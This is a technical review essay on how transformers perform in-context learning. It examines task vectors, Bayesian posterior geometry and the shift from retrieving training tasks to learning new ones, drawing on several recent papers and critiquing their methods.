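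Training on in-context prompts gives a worse vector in this model. In the proof, $W_V$ then also grows along some of the word vectors, so $h_0$ has substantial components along both $a_k$ and $b_k$. Suppose $h_0$ points halfway between the two and the query is "France". The sum is roughly $0.81a_k - 0.29b_k$, which scores 0.81 for "capital" and only 0.78 for "Paris".

### The convergence theorem

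The test error is the probability that the right answer does not get the highest score. Bu and colleagues prove that, for any $\varepsilon > 0$, a model trained on questions reaches a test error of at most $\varepsilon$, with high probability, after a number of steps that grows with $\log(1/\varepsilon)$. This holds whether the test prompts are made of word pairs or full questions. A model trained on either kind of in-context prompt has a test error that does not shrink towards zero.

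The theorem needs many dimensions, enough training sentences for every concept, small initial weights and little noise. It also needs test prompts with at least on the order of

$$J = \frac{\log(1/\varepsilon)}{2\log K}$$

demonstrations. We can see where such a formula comes from by asking how the model could mistake the task. A given unrelated concept appears in all $2J$ words of the demonstrations with probability $K^{-2J}$, and setting this equal to $\varepsilon$ gives the formula. With 100 concepts, a single demonstration already brings the probability down to 1 in 10,000.

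The model can also form the task vector from the demonstrations without a query, and the vector from one prompt can be added to any other query for the same task. Both results match the injection experiments.

In simulations, the model trained on questions quickly reached zero error, while models trained on in-context prompts stayed at an error of about 0.2, even when trained for 5,000 epochs instead of 2,000. The simulations used only two concepts, or four input-answer pairs in total, so they illustrate the theorem but hardly test it at the scale its conditions describe.

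The comparison between the two kinds of data probably doesn't extend to larger models. Bu and colleagues attribute the failure to words that occur in both the demonstrations and the query. Such repeats are almost unavoidable with only two pairs per task, because 14 random demonstrations leave out the query's own pair in only about one prompt in 16,000. A task with 200 countries would produce far fewer repeats. The small transformers of Yang and colleagues and of Gibson and colleagues did form usable task vectors, although their training data contained no questions that named the task.

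### New words and new concepts

A second proposition concerns test data that differ from the training data. The model can handle a new vocabulary under these conditions:

- Each new concept vector is a combination of the old ones with no negative coefficients.
- The new word vectors can point in any direction that is perpendicular to the new concepts and to one another.
- Irrelevant tokens can also be new, as long as they are perpendicular to everything else.

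The new concepts must also be perpendicular to one another, which makes the first condition stricter. Two combinations without negative coefficients are perpendicular only if they have no old concept in common. A test vocabulary could contain $(a_1 + a_2)/\sqrt{2}$ together with $a_3$, but not with $(a_2 + a_3)/\sqrt{2}$. The theorem therefore covers new mixtures, but not a set of tasks that reuse the same parts in different combinations. Kobayashi and colleagues tested such a set.

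The second condition assumes a lot. If a new country has the vector $0.1a_k + b^\ast$ and its capital has $a_k + b^\ast$, the model names the capital correctly without having seen either word in training. No learner could work out a country's capital from the capitals of other countries. The model succeeds because the embeddings already encode which capital belongs to the country, and adding $a_k$ is enough to retrieve it.

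The model can also handle prompts whose demonstrations share up to three concepts, as long as the prompts contain few unrelated concepts. (The printed bound on concepts per word can't hold, because it also counts the shared ones. Presumably it should count only the others.) For these prompts, the task vector is roughly a weighted average of the concept vectors. Bu and colleagues interpret the weights as the model's confidence in each task.

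### What the data model already contains

The theorem covers the whole course of gradient descent from random weights. It is stronger in this respect than Dong and colleagues' result, which describes points where the gradient is zero but doesn't establish whether training reaches them. In the theorem's setting, training finds which tokens to attend to, which direction to amplify, and which directions to leave alone.

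Bu and colleagues choose embeddings in which every answer differs from its input by the same multiple of $a_k$, and training never changes them. The residual connection adds the task vector to the query, and the vector's length already suits the embeddings. The training questions also contain the task vector as a token. So the proof explains how a transformer learns to retrieve a direction that solves the task, but not why such a direction exists.

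Bu and colleagues rely on measurements in language models to support this. They plot hidden states from layer 22 of GPT-2 Medium for countries and capitals, and for symbolic creatures and their countries of origin. In both plots, adding one vector takes the inputs approximately to their answers. But the plots show only two or three of the 1,024 dimensions, so the vectors could differ considerably in the others. In their theory, the vector that turns countries into capitals exactly matches the model's representation of the word "capital", but the researchers concede that it does not in the language model. The embeddings in a real model also change throughout training, and perhaps this geometry and the ability to use it develop together.

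### A small subspace in Llama

If tasks correspond to a few directions, changing only those directions should change the task. Tang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning*, start from linear regression in which the weights vary only within an $r$-dimensional subspace:

$$w = U\beta$$

The $r$ columns of $U$ are the relevant directions, and $\beta$ contains $r$ numbers that specify the task. Tang and colleagues show that ridge regression's prediction splits into a regression on the $r$ coordinates $U^\top x$ and a leakage term from the remaining directions. The error in estimating $\beta$ depends on $r$, not on the full number of dimensions. Because this theorem is about ridge regression and doesn't show that a trained transformer uses such a subspace, they looked for one in Llama-3-8B.

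They used 34 factual relations, such as country to capital, with 12 demonstrations per prompt. For each query, they ran the model on an intact prompt and on a corrupted one, for example with shuffled answers. They then moved part of the difference between the two hidden states at the query into the corrupted run, at layer 30 of 32:

| What they moved into the corrupted run | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 40.0% |
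| The 73-dimensional subspace | 60.5% |
| The other 4,023 dimensions | 40.0% |
| The whole hidden state | 65.5% |
| (Intact prompt, for comparison) | 66.0% |

In a separate test, attempts to make the model switch to another relation succeeded in 58.8% of cases with the learned subspace, but in only 2.3% with a random subspace of the same size and 3.3% with a subspace from an unrelated task. The subspace's size alone therefore can't explain the effect.

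It is less clear that the subspace holds the task. Both runs contain the same query, and the model may already have worked out the answer by layer 30. Moving the answer would then restore accuracy just as well. The size of the subspace makes it more likely that it holds the answer. Tang and colleagues found the subspace by correlating hidden states with a matrix of targets. If those targets recorded only which of the 34 relations a prompt showed, the method could not have produced more than 34 dimensions. It produced 73, so the targets must also vary within a relation, probably with the answer.

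Taking the vector from a different query, as Hendel and colleagues did, would remove this ambiguity. One could test the additive account directly by averaging the change over many queries for a relation and adding that average to new queries.

### Predicting answers one coordinate at a time

Lee and Vijayan (2026), in *Functional Subspace, Where Language Models Can Use Vector Algebra to Solve Problems*, tested a looser kind of arithmetic on six models and six tasks, including antonyms and capitals. They took the 30 directions along which the hidden states vary most. Along each direction separately, they fitted the answer token's coordinate from those of the query and the separator before the answer:

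$$a = \alpha q + \beta s + \gamma$$

They measured the fit by $R^2$, the share of the variation in $a$ that the formula accounts for. The three best fits averaged between 0.65 and 0.99, depending on the model and task. When they shuffled the answers among the examples, the figure fell to 0.02 or less.

A good fit is weaker evidence for the additive account than it seems, because that account requires $\alpha = 1$ and the same shift for every query. Here the coefficients are free and the separator's coordinate can change with the example. Neighbouring tokens may also have similar coordinates for reasons unrelated to the task. If a direction encodes a token's position in the prompt, the query, separator and answer of one example will have nearly the same coordinate along it, and shuffling the answers across examples will remove that similarity. Shuffling answers only among examples at the same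 position in the prompt would control for this.

Lee and Vijayan also changed the last separator's hidden state in five middle layers of four models. On three tasks, changes along the three best-fitting directions altered the answer in 70 to 100% of prompts, except for one task in Gemma, where 9% changed. Equally large changes along the three worst-fitting directions altered it in 0 to 25%. The well-fitting directions therefore affect the output, but Lee and Vijayan recorded only whether the answer changed, not whether it became the one the fitted formula predicts.

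## Does the vector record a belief about which task is in play?

If a model can't yet tell which of two tasks a prompt shows, its hidden state might lie between the two task vectors. Bu and colleagues interpreted the weights in such mixtures as degrees of confidence. Han and colleagues assumed that the network averages over tasks, weighting each by its posterior probability, and Kwon and colleagues used the same formula to motivate their use of task vectors. Nobody knows the exact posterior for a pretrained language model, so we can't check the weights against it. Yan, Yang and Zhong compared the weights with the posterior in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026), using small transformers for which they knew every training task and could calculate the posterior at each token.

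### Task vectors as centred averages

Let $z$ be one of $K$ training tasks, and let $h_t$ be the hidden state at position $t$ after some fixed layer. Write $\mu_t$ for the average of $h_t$ over all tasks. The task vector for task $k$ is

$$\theta_k = \lim_{t\to\infty}\big(\mathbb{E}[h_t \mid z = k] - \mu_t\big)$$

We estimate the vector for task $k$ by running the model on many sequences from that task, averaging the hidden states near the end, and subtracting the average over all tasks. The subtraction removes whatever the tasks have in common. If all tasks are equally frequent, the $K$ vectors add up to zero.

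This definition alone doesn't guarantee that the vectors describe how the model identifies its task. Even a network with random weights would have different averages for different tasks, because the tasks produce different tokens. Yan and colleagues therefore state four properties that the hidden states should have if the vectors do describe how the model identifies its task.

### Four properties of the hidden state

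The framework covers sequences in which the next token depends only on the task and the current token, as in a Markov chain. Once the model has identified the task, these two facts are all it needs. The first property is that they eventually determine the hidden state. Let $\mu_{t,k,a}$ be the average state for task $k$ when the current token is $a$, and write

$$h_t = \mu_{t,z,s_t} + \varepsilon_t$$

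where $s_t$ is the current token. The expected squared length of the remainder $\varepsilon_t$ should shrink to zero as the sequence gets longer.

The second property is that the task and the token contribute separately:

$$h_t \approx \mu_t + \theta_z + \nu_{s_t}$$

Here $\nu_a$ is a vector for token $a$. Changing the task then shifts the hidden state by the same amount, whatever the current token.

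Early in a sequence, the model can't be sure of the task. The third property is that its hidden state then contains a weighted average of the task vectors,

$$h_t \approx \mu_t + \sum_{k=1}^{K} \beta_{t,k}\,\theta_k + \nu_{s_t}$$

with weights that are never negative and sum to 1. The fourth is that these weights match the posterior:

$$\beta_{t,k} \approx P(z = k \mid s_1, \dots, s_t)$$

The fourth property includes the third. It also leads to the second once the posterior settles on one task, because the sum then reduces to $\theta_z$. The second implies the first, because the group average has the smallest squared error of all predictions that use only the task and the token, so if the additive formula comes close to the hidden state, the group average comes at least as close.

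### Three dice and a triangle

Suppose a model has trained on three dice, A, B and C, which show a six with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Let their task vectors be $(0, 2)$, $(-3, -1)$ and $(3, -1)$, the corners of a triangle centred on zero. For simplicity, we record only whether each roll is a six and leave out $\mu_t$ and the token vectors.

| Latest roll | P(A) | P(B) | P(C) | Point in the triangle | Chance that the next roll is a six |
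|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none yet | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | (0, 0) | 0.33 |
| six | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | (−0.60, 0.80) | 0.46 |
| not a six | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.17 | (−0.67, 0.33) | 0.40 |
| six | 0.67 | 0.29 | 0.04 | (−0.75, 1.00) | 0.49 |
| six | 0.81 | 0.18 | 0.01 | (−0.51, 1.44) | 0.54 |

After the second roll, for example, multiplying each probability by the likelihood of the roll gives $0.6 \times 0.4 = 0.24$, $0.3 \times 0.7 = 0.21$ and $0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.09$. Dividing by their sum, 0.54, gives the third row. The point's position is the average of the corners, weighted by these probabilities, so it starts at the centre and ends near A.

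We can also recover the posterior from the point. If the point has coordinates $(u, v)$, then P(A) is $(v+1)/3$ and P(C) − P(B) is $u/3$.

The fourth property requires more than a drift towards the right corner. Every six doubles the odds of A against B. If the hidden state stored the logarithm of those odds, each six would move it by the same distance, however many had come before. The posterior, by contrast, moves in smaller steps as it nears the corner. The posterior is harder to compute than the log odds but makes prediction easier, since the chance of another six is the average of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, weighted by the posterior.

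### Measurements in three small models

Yan and colleagues trained a separate transformer for each of three kinds of task:

- In the dice experiment, each task was a six-sided die with random face probabilities, and a sequence contained 128 rolls.
- In the regression experiment, each task was a weight vector with six Gaussian entries. A sequence had 64 inputs and answers, with a noise variance of 0.25.
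- In the third experiment, each task was a Markov chain with six states and random transition probabilities, and sequences were 192 tokens long. *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning* (2024) had already proposed mixtures of Markov chains as a test bed.

In the experiments on the four properties, training used only three tasks of each kind. The hidden states had 128 numbers, and the models had 6 layers, or 16 for regression. The researchers estimated the task vectors from 1,024 sequences per task. For regression, they used the hidden states at the inputs, where the model has to predict the answer.

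To test the first two properties, they measured how much the hidden states at the last position vary. They then split the variation explained by task and token into an additive part and a part that depends on the particular combination of the two.

| Experiment | Variation that task and token leave unexplained, across layers | Non-additive share in a middle layer | Non-additive share in the last layer measured |
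|---|---|---|---|
| Dice | 0.4–2.5% | 1.2% | 0.4% |
| Regression | 4.0–8.4% | 0.7% | 11.7% |
| Markov chains | 0.5–7.1% | 1.9% | 51.2% |

The first property holds well in every layer. The second holds in the middle layers but breaks down in the late layers, much more severely in the Markov-chain model than in the regression model.

The weighted average of task vectors also fits well in most layers and at most positions, with $R^2$ close to 1. In the last two layers of the Markov-chain model, $R^2$ levels off at 0.60 and 0.52. These figures overstate the fit because the formula also includes the token vectors. In the fourth layer of the same model, $R^2$ was 0.90 with the real task vectors and still 0.58 with random vectors of the same length.

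The comparison with the posterior is more convincing. In that layer, a linear fit from the model's weights to the exact posterior had an $R^2$ of 0.98 on held-out data, compared with 0.16 for random vectors. The match did not depend on forcing the weights to be non-negative. However, three random chains are usually easy to tell apart, so one chain probably has nearly all the posterior probability for most of a 192-token sequence. Any model that recognises the chain will match the posterior in that part of the sequence, so the early positions are the better test. In the plots, the weights also follow the posterior at these early positions.

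Yan and colleagues also looked for the vectors without using task labels, because averaging by task always gives one vector per task and could have produced the triangle by itself. They removed the effect of the current token, found the main directions of variation and sorted the hidden states into three clusters. Each cluster contained sequences from only one task, and the cluster centres gave essentially the same results as the labelled averages.

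The 16-layer regression model has clear task vectors, unlike the eight-layer models of Yang and colleagues, probably because its vector only has to identify one of three weight vectors, whereas theirs had to encode weights from a continuous range.

### Why additivity fails in the late layers

The next token of a Markov chain depends on both the chain and the current state. After state 3, chain A might be most likely to move to state 1 and chain B to state 5, while after state 4 it might be the other way round. Adding a task part to a token part can't express this reversal, because each possible next state gets one score for the chain and a separate score for the current state. Some layer therefore has to combine the two before the model produces its output.

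Regression also needs a joint computation, because the answer $w \cdot x$ multiplies the weights by the input. The dice task doesn't, since the current roll has no effect on the next one. This matches the table, where additivity holds through to the last layer only for dice.

Yan and colleagues explain the failure in terms of the output. They fitted the Markov-chain model's hidden states using the task, the current token and the model's scores for the next token. In the first two layers, the scores accounted for only 4 to 5% of the variation that the other two factors left unexplained, compared with 86% in the last layer. The task's corresponding share peaked at about 70% in the third and fourth layers and then fell to 42%. They conclude that the late layers hold only the prediction, with no genuine interaction between task and token. But the prediction itself depends jointly on task and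 token, so the two descriptions are compatible.

The last layer still contains information about the posterior. When the researchers projected its hidden states onto the plane of the triangle, the weights matched the posterior even more closely than in the middle layers. But the formula no longer describes the whole hidden state, because much of that state now lies outside the plane.

### Moving the state within the triangle

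To test whether the later layers use the weights on the task vectors, Yan and colleagues replaced only the part of the hidden state that lies in the plane. They drew random target weights $\alpha^*$ and set

$$h_t' = \mu_t + \sum_{k} \alpha^*_{t,k}\,\theta_k + (I - P)(h_t - \mu_t)$$

where $P$ projects onto the plane of the task vectors. They did this at every position in one layer, let the remaining layers finish, and compared the output with the exact prediction for the mixture $\alpha^*$. For dice and Markov chains, they measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are the same.

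| Experiment | Measure | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dice | divergence from the intended mixture | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| Markov chains | divergence from the intended mixture | 0.23 | 0.06 |
| Regression | root-mean-square error | 2.8 | 1.1 |

All three models moved most of the way to the intended prediction, although the tokens in the prompt still came from the original task. The regression error remains considerable relative to the correct answers, which have a typical size of about 2.4 with six standard Gaussian weights.

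This test is stricter than the patching experiment of Han and colleagues, which measured only the error. It also targets intermediate points, unlike Gibson and colleagues' switch from one Markov chain to another.

The points between the corners matter because a model could choose the most likely task and ignore the others. For Markov chains, moving the state to the corner of the most likely task reduced the average divergence from 0.23 to 0.09, which is over 80% of the improvement from using the full mixture, so the average is weak evidence for mixing. The location of the errors is better evidence, because the error stayed low throughout the triangle with the full mixture, while even a perfect prediction for the single most likely task is accurate only near the corners.

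The plane alone isn't enough either. Swapping two corners reduced the divergence only to 0.14, and relabelling all three left it at 0.20. Rotating the triangle by 30° within its plane gave 0.075, compared with 0.062 for the correct corners. The later layers therefore respond to a particular position for each task.

The non-additive part of the hidden state might explain some of the remaining error. Much of it could lie outside the plane, where the intervention leaves it unchanged, so it would still reflect the original task. It makes up 12.5% of the variation that task and token explain in the fourth layer of the Markov-chain model, which was used for the tests with swapped and rotated corners, but only 1.9% in the third layer. Repeating the tests in the third layer would show how much the non-additive part contributes to the error.

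### A state that suffices for Bayesian prediction

For these tasks too, the best possible prediction averages the tasks' own predictions, weighted by the posterior. Yan and colleagues prove that if a hidden state satisfies the third and fourth properties exactly, two more transformer layers can turn it into this prediction to any desired accuracy. The proof switches off attention in both layers, leaving only their feed-forward networks.

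The first network has one unit for every pair of a task and a token. The unit for chain A and state 4 adds the weight of A to a number that is 1 if the current state is 4 and 0 otherwise. It then subtracts 1 and replaces a negative result by zero. Suppose the posterior is (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and the current state is 4:

- The unit for A and state 4 computes $0.6 + 1 - 1 = 0.6$.
- The unit for A and state 5 computes $0.6 + 0 - 1 = -0.4$, which becomes 0.

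Only the three units for state 4 stay active, and their values are the posterior. Each unit multiplies its value by a stored list of transition probabilities for its chain and state, and the weighted lists sum to the posterior-weighted prediction. The second network takes logarithms because the output softmax exponentiates its input.

The theorem assumes that the task and token vectors are linearly independent, so that each unit can read one weight without interference from the others. Centred task vectors sum to zero, so they are never independent, but the proof avoids this problem by moving a common vector from $\mu_t$ into each of them. The theorem also assumes that a fixed linear map can remove $\mu_t$ without changing the task and token vectors, and that no transition probability is too close to zero. Finally, it assumes that the network has no layer normalisation, although the trained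 models do.

With three chains and six states, the first network needs only 18 units, while the trained models have 512 in each layer. But the number needed grows in proportion to the number of tasks. This is consistent with what Gibson and colleagues found, that the part of the network that reads the task vector limits how many chains a model can memorise. The vectors must also be linearly independent, so a hidden state with 128 numbers has room for at most 122 task vectors alongside six token vectors.

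The theorem is about what a transformer can compute, not what it learns in training. It assumes that earlier layers have put the posterior into the hidden state, which may be the harder part of the problem. Mittal and colleagues also found, with their compressed vectors, that a network does not always learn to use such a state well. The evidence that the models here learned something similar to the theorem's construction comes from moving the hidden state within the triangle.

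### Chains with a longer memory

The framework extends to chains in which the next token depends on the last $w$ tokens, if we group hidden states by all $w$ tokens. Yan and colleagues tested such chains in models also trained on 64 rarer tasks. With eight possible tokens and $w = 2$, grouping by the task and the current token left 66% of the variation unexplained, while grouping by the task and the last two tokens left 13%.

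The reported figures look even better for longer windows. With $w = 5$, for example, the unexplained share falls from 77% to 2%, though the 2% could partly reflect a lack of data. Eight tokens can form 32,768 different windows of length five, so if this analysis used 1,024 sequences per task, like the main experiments, most windows that occurred would have occurred only once, and a group with a single member has no variation. The posterior comparison avoids this problem, and for $w$ up to 3 the weights matched the posterior about as well as they did for ordinary chains.

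### The bracket language

In a fourth experiment, Yan and colleagues used tasks for which no fixed window is long enough. Each task is one of the 16,796 balanced strings of 20 brackets. The model receives the brackets in order, scattered among random numbers. At each position, the next bracket appears with probability 1/4. For a string that starts with "(()", a sequence might begin 3, (, 0, 5, (, 2, ).

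Even if the string is known, the current token isn't enough to predict the next bracket, which also depends on how many brackets have already appeared. Grouping hidden states by the complete history of brackets left only 2 to 4% of the variation unexplained, while grouping them by the number of brackets still open, a natural short summary, left 58 to 84%, depending on the layer.

A classifier could also recover the history, identifying the correct one 98.6% of the time from a two-dimensional projection of the last layer's hidden states. Seven brackets have 35 possible histories but only four possible counts of open brackets. Yan and colleagues conclude that the model keeps the whole history and forms no compact summary, so task vectors in their sense don't exist here.

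They also report that at some positions, nearly all the variation remains after conditioning on the string and its last three brackets. This is hard to reconcile with the measurements above, because the string and the number of brackets so far determine the history, and the history explains almost all the variation. Both results can hold only if the first analysis grouped or scaled the data differently.

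Whether prediction requires the whole history depends on which strings the model trains on. There are five balanced strings of six brackets: ((())), (()()), (())(), ()(()) and ()()(). Suppose all five are equally likely. The histories "(()" and "()(" both have three brackets with one still open. Each leaves two possible strings, one continuing with an opening bracket and the other with a closing one, so both histories lead to the same prediction. For any fixed length, if all balanced strings are equally likely, the number of brackets so far and the number still open are enough to predict the next bracket. But if training leaves out ()(()), "()(" must continue with a closing bracket while "(()" can still continue with either, so the two histories need different predictions.

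If training included all 16,796 strings equally often, a compact summary was therefore available, and the model stored more than was necessary. A stored history also determines the posterior, because the strings that are still possible are exactly those that begin with it. So the hidden state may contain a belief about the task, but not in the form the theorem requires, because weights on 16,796 independent task vectors would need at least 16,796 dimensions and the hidden state has 128.

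## What happens when the task was not in the training data?

A posterior over known tasks consists only of a probability for each of them. The model in the earlier example has learned three dice, A, B and C, which show a six with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Suppose it now receives rolls from a new die that shows a six with probability 0.8. No mixture of the known dice gives the right prediction, because every mixture gives a six a probability between 0.1 and 0.6.

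Even when a mixture of dice would give the right prediction, the posterior concentrates on a single die. For a new die that rolls a six with probability 0.5, the right mixture is two parts A to one part B. But rolls of this die favour A slightly over B on average, and the evidence accumulates. After 1,000 rolls, A almost certainly has nearly all the probability, so the model predicts a six with probability 0.6, however many more rolls it receives.

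To distinguish all possible six-sided dice, the hidden state has to leave the plane of the three task vectors, because a die has five free probabilities and a point in the plane has only two coordinates. This is true even if the model can use any point in the plane, inside or outside the triangle, regardless of the posterior.

### How far the hidden state has to move

Yan and colleagues turn this comparison of dimensions into a lower bound. For a task $z$ and a fixed current token, let $\mu(z)$ be the average hidden state late in a long sequence, and let $p(z)$ be the correct probabilities for the next token. Let $k_\star$ be the dimension of the task-vector subspace, and $d_0$ the number of independent directions in which $p(z)$ can vary. For three six-sided dice, $k_\star = 2$ and $d_0 = 5$. The theorem makes four assumptions about the tasks near some new task:

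- In a long sequence, the task and the current token determine the hidden state, and $\mu(z)$ approaches a limit.
- Two hidden states at distance $r$ lead to predictions that differ by at most $Lr$.
- The model's predictions are within $\delta$ of the correct ones.
- The states $\mu(z)$ are never more than a distance $C$ apart.

Let $\mathcal{S}$ be the task-vector subspace, shifted so that it passes through the states of the known tasks. Then

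$$\sup_z\, \mathrm{dist}\big(\mu(z), \mathcal{S}\big) \;\ge\; \frac{c - \delta}{L} - \frac{C}{2^{d_0/k_\star} - 1}$$

where $c$ is a positive constant that depends on how quickly the correct predictions change from one task to the next.

The proof works by counting how many tasks fit into the available space. Halving the spacing between dice multiplies their number by $2^5 = 32$, but it multiplies the number of equally spaced points in a plane by only $2^2 = 4$. If every die needs its own prediction, the second assumption requires the hidden states to stay apart, and at a fine enough spacing the plane cannot hold them all.

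But for three dice, this formula never gives a positive number. If the predictions are exact, the hidden states must spread over a distance of at least $8c/L$ to produce them all, so $C$ is at least that large. Since $2^{5/2} - 1$ is only about 4.7, the second term outweighs the first. The general version of the theorem, which allows any spacing between tasks, still gives a positive bound if the predictions are accurate enough.

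The new states can be a positive distance from the subspace without being orthogonal to it. The task vectors can be pictured as arrows on the floor of a room, starting from its centre. If a point is one metre above the floor and ten metres horizontally from the centre, the line from the centre to that point is almost parallel to the floor. The theorem requires the height and allows the horizontal distance. It also assumes accurate predictions for new tasks, so it doesn't establish when training produces a model that can make them.

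### Retrieval and learning from one posterior

Task retrieval means recognising one of the training tasks, and task learning means working out a task that was not among them. A Bayesian model can do both if its prior gives every task some probability. Lin and Lee show this for their clustered regression tasks, where cluster $m$ is a Gaussian around a centre $w_m$. The posterior is again a mixture of Gaussians, and the best prediction for the query $x_q$ is

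$$\hat y = x_q \cdot \sum_m \tilde\pi_m\, \tilde w_m$$

where $\tilde\pi_m$ is the cluster's updated probability and $\tilde w_m$ its updated centre. In their definition, the model is retrieving while changes in the probabilities dominate, and learning while movements of the centres dominate.

The two speeds are easy to compare with a single weight and inputs that all equal 1. If the true weight is $w^\ast$ and the answers contain no noise, then after $k$ demonstrations

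$$\tilde w_m = \frac{w_m + k\delta_w w^\ast}{1 + k\delta_w}, \qquad \delta_w = \frac{\sigma_w^2}{\sigma_y^2}$$

Here $\sigma_w^2$ is the variance within a cluster and $\sigma_y^2$ the noise variance that the model expects. Suppose there are two equally likely clusters, centred on 1 and −1, with $\sigma_w = 0.1$ and $\sigma_y = 0.5$, and the prompt shows a task with weight 0.4:

| Demonstrations | Probability of the cluster at 1 | Its updated centre | Predicted weight | Squared error |
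|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.16 |
| 1 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.24 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.25 |
| 25 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.09 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.01 |

One demonstration is almost enough to identify the closer cluster, but moving the centre takes dozens. In between, the error is higher than with no demonstrations, because the retrieved cluster fits the task worse than the initial guess of zero. Lin and Lee call this rise "early ascent" and prove that it occurs if the clusters are narrow enough and the misleading cluster's centre, used alone, would predict worse than the model does without demonstrations.

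The three dice correspond to clusters of zero width, so $\delta_w = 0$, the centres never move, and the model can only retrieve. Lin and Lee analyse an ideal predictor that knows the prior, so their result doesn't establish which prior a transformer acts on after training on a finite list of tasks.

### How many training tasks does learning require?

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) studied this question in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*. They drew $M$ weight vectors, each with eight Gaussian entries, and trained an eight-layer transformer on noisy regression problems that used only those vectors. $M$ is the task diversity. Each prompt contained 16 inputs with their answers.

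They compared the transformer with two exact calculations. One is ridge regression, which is optimal for new Gaussian weight vectors. The other is retrieval, which averages the training vectors $w^{(i)}$ in proportion to how well they fit the demonstrations:

$$\hat w = \frac{\sum_i e^{-E_i/2\sigma^2}\, w^{(i)}}{\sum_i e^{-E_i/2\sigma^2}}, \qquad E_i = \sum_j \big(y_j - w^{(i)}\cdot x_j\big)^2$$

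Retrieval gives the lowest possible training loss. With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer matched retrieval and did poorly on new tasks. As the number of training tasks $M$ grew, its predictions moved towards ridge regression. At $2^{15}$ tasks, it did about as well as ridge regression on new tasks, while retrieval was still much worse. The transformer handled new tasks better because it had not found the predictor with the lowest training loss.

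To test whether incomplete training explained this, Raventós and colleagues gave the model more sequences for each task. The extra data moved the model away from ridge regression when there were between $2^{10}$ and $2^{14}$ (16,384) tasks, and closer to it from $2^{15}$ (32,768) tasks on. Larger batches and longer training did not change the threshold. A smaller model had a lower threshold, between $2^{11}$ and $2^{12}$ tasks. Stronger weight decay, which penalises large weights, also lowered the threshold but made the predictions worse.

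Raventós and colleagues call the result non-Bayesian. That is true with respect to the $M$ training tasks, but ridge regression is the Bayesian answer for a Gaussian prior. They also tested whether the model just stores the training vectors imprecisely, by replacing each vector in the retrieval formula with a narrow Gaussian centered on it and choosing the width that worked best on new tasks. The transformer still did better, so imprecise storage of this kind doesn't explain its accuracy.

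A much simpler model needs far fewer tasks. Letey describes joint work with Yue Lu and others on the linear-attention layer with the trained matrix $\Gamma$. They trained it on $k$ weight vectors of dimension $d$ and calculated how much larger its error is on new tasks than on training tasks. In the limit of long prompts and many training sequences, the difference is

$$\left(1 + \frac{\rho}{1+\rho}\right)\left(1 - \frac{k}{d}\right) \;\text{ for } k < d, \qquad 0 \;\text{ for } k > d$$

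where $\rho$ is the noise variance. The factor $1 - k/d$ has a simple explanation. Fewer than $d$ training vectors leave some directions of $w$ unused, so training gives $\Gamma$ no reason to respond to them. A new weight vector has, on average, a share $1 - k/d$ of its squared length in those directions. Once the training vectors span the whole space, nothing is missing.

With eight dimensions, the linear layer needs about eight tasks to generalise, while the transformer of Raventós and colleagues needed more than 16,000. The layer cannot store tasks one by one, so a matrix that works for $d$ independent tasks works for all of them. A deep transformer can also retrieve stored tasks, and retrieval competes with the general method as long as it lowers the training loss. Letey reports that a transformer with softmax attention also generalises after far fewer tasks than retrieval would need.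 But the transformer of Raventós and colleagues was still retrieving with 64 tasks in eight dimensions, so having more tasks than dimensions isn't always enough. In both studies, the number of tasks needed grows roughly in proportion to the dimension. When Raventós and colleagues doubled the dimension from 8 to 16 and then to 32, the threshold roughly doubled each time.

### Three frequent tasks and many rare ones

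Yan and colleagues wanted to see retrieval and learning in the same model. Three frequent tasks made up 90% of their training sequences, and between 1 and 1,024 rare tasks made up the other 10%. They tested the models on new tasks from the same distribution as the training tasks and compared their predictions with two Bayesian calculations, one with a prior over the training tasks and one with a prior over all possible tasks.

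For dice, the second calculation only requires counting. If face $a$ has come up $n_a$ times in $t$ rolls, its predicted probability is

$$\frac{n_a + 1}{t + 6}$$

so four sixes in ten rolls give 5/16. For Markov chains, the same formula applies to the transitions out of the current state, and for regression the calculation is ridge regression again.

With few rare tasks, the models' predictions were closer to retrieval. With many, they were closer to learning, and the more rare tasks there were, the earlier in training the change came. Width mattered as well. For Markov chains, the number of rare tasks at which the model switched rose with the size of the hidden state:

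| Numbers in the hidden state | Rare tasks at the switch (approximate) |
|---|---|
| 32 | 32 |
| 64 | 84 |
| 128 | 147 |
| 256 | 315 |
| 512 | 388 |

Up to a width of 256, this is roughly one rare task per dimension. That would make sense if every known task needed an independent direction, as in the theorem about Bayesian prediction. But the next experiment shows that one task per dimension isn't a strict limit.

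In the original design, adding rare tasks leaves less data for each one. Yan and colleagues therefore trained models of width 128 in which every rare task kept the share of the data it had with 64 rare tasks, about 6,000 sequences. With 256 rare tasks, these models were still closer to retrieval, even though a hidden state of 128 numbers cannot hold 256 independent directions. In the original design, where 256 tasks had about 1,500 sequences each, the model had already switched away from retrieval. Yan and colleagues conclude that the shrinking data per task drives the switch, while width only shifts the point at which it happens.

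The first part of this conclusion seems too strong. Even with constant data per task, the preference for retrieval was weaker at 256 rare tasks than at 64. The design can't extend to 1,024 tasks, because they would need more data than the whole training set. The closest run gave each task about 3,000 sequences, and that model did switch from retrieval to learning, but it had both more tasks and less data per task, so either could have caused the switch. Raventós and colleagues also found that, above their threshold, more data per task strengthens learning. Data per task may determine whether a model retrieves or learns when there are a few hundred tasks, but have less effect when there are tens of thousands.

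### The overlap with the task-vector subspace

Yan and colleagues next measured where the hidden states for new tasks lie. They averaged the states over many sequences of a new task and calculated $R^2$, the share of the average's squared length that falls within the plane of the three frequent tasks. $R^2$ was high in every model at the start of training. With few rare tasks it stayed high, and the new tasks landed inside the triangle or near it. With 1,024 rare tasks it fell close to zero as the new tasks moved far outside the triangle.

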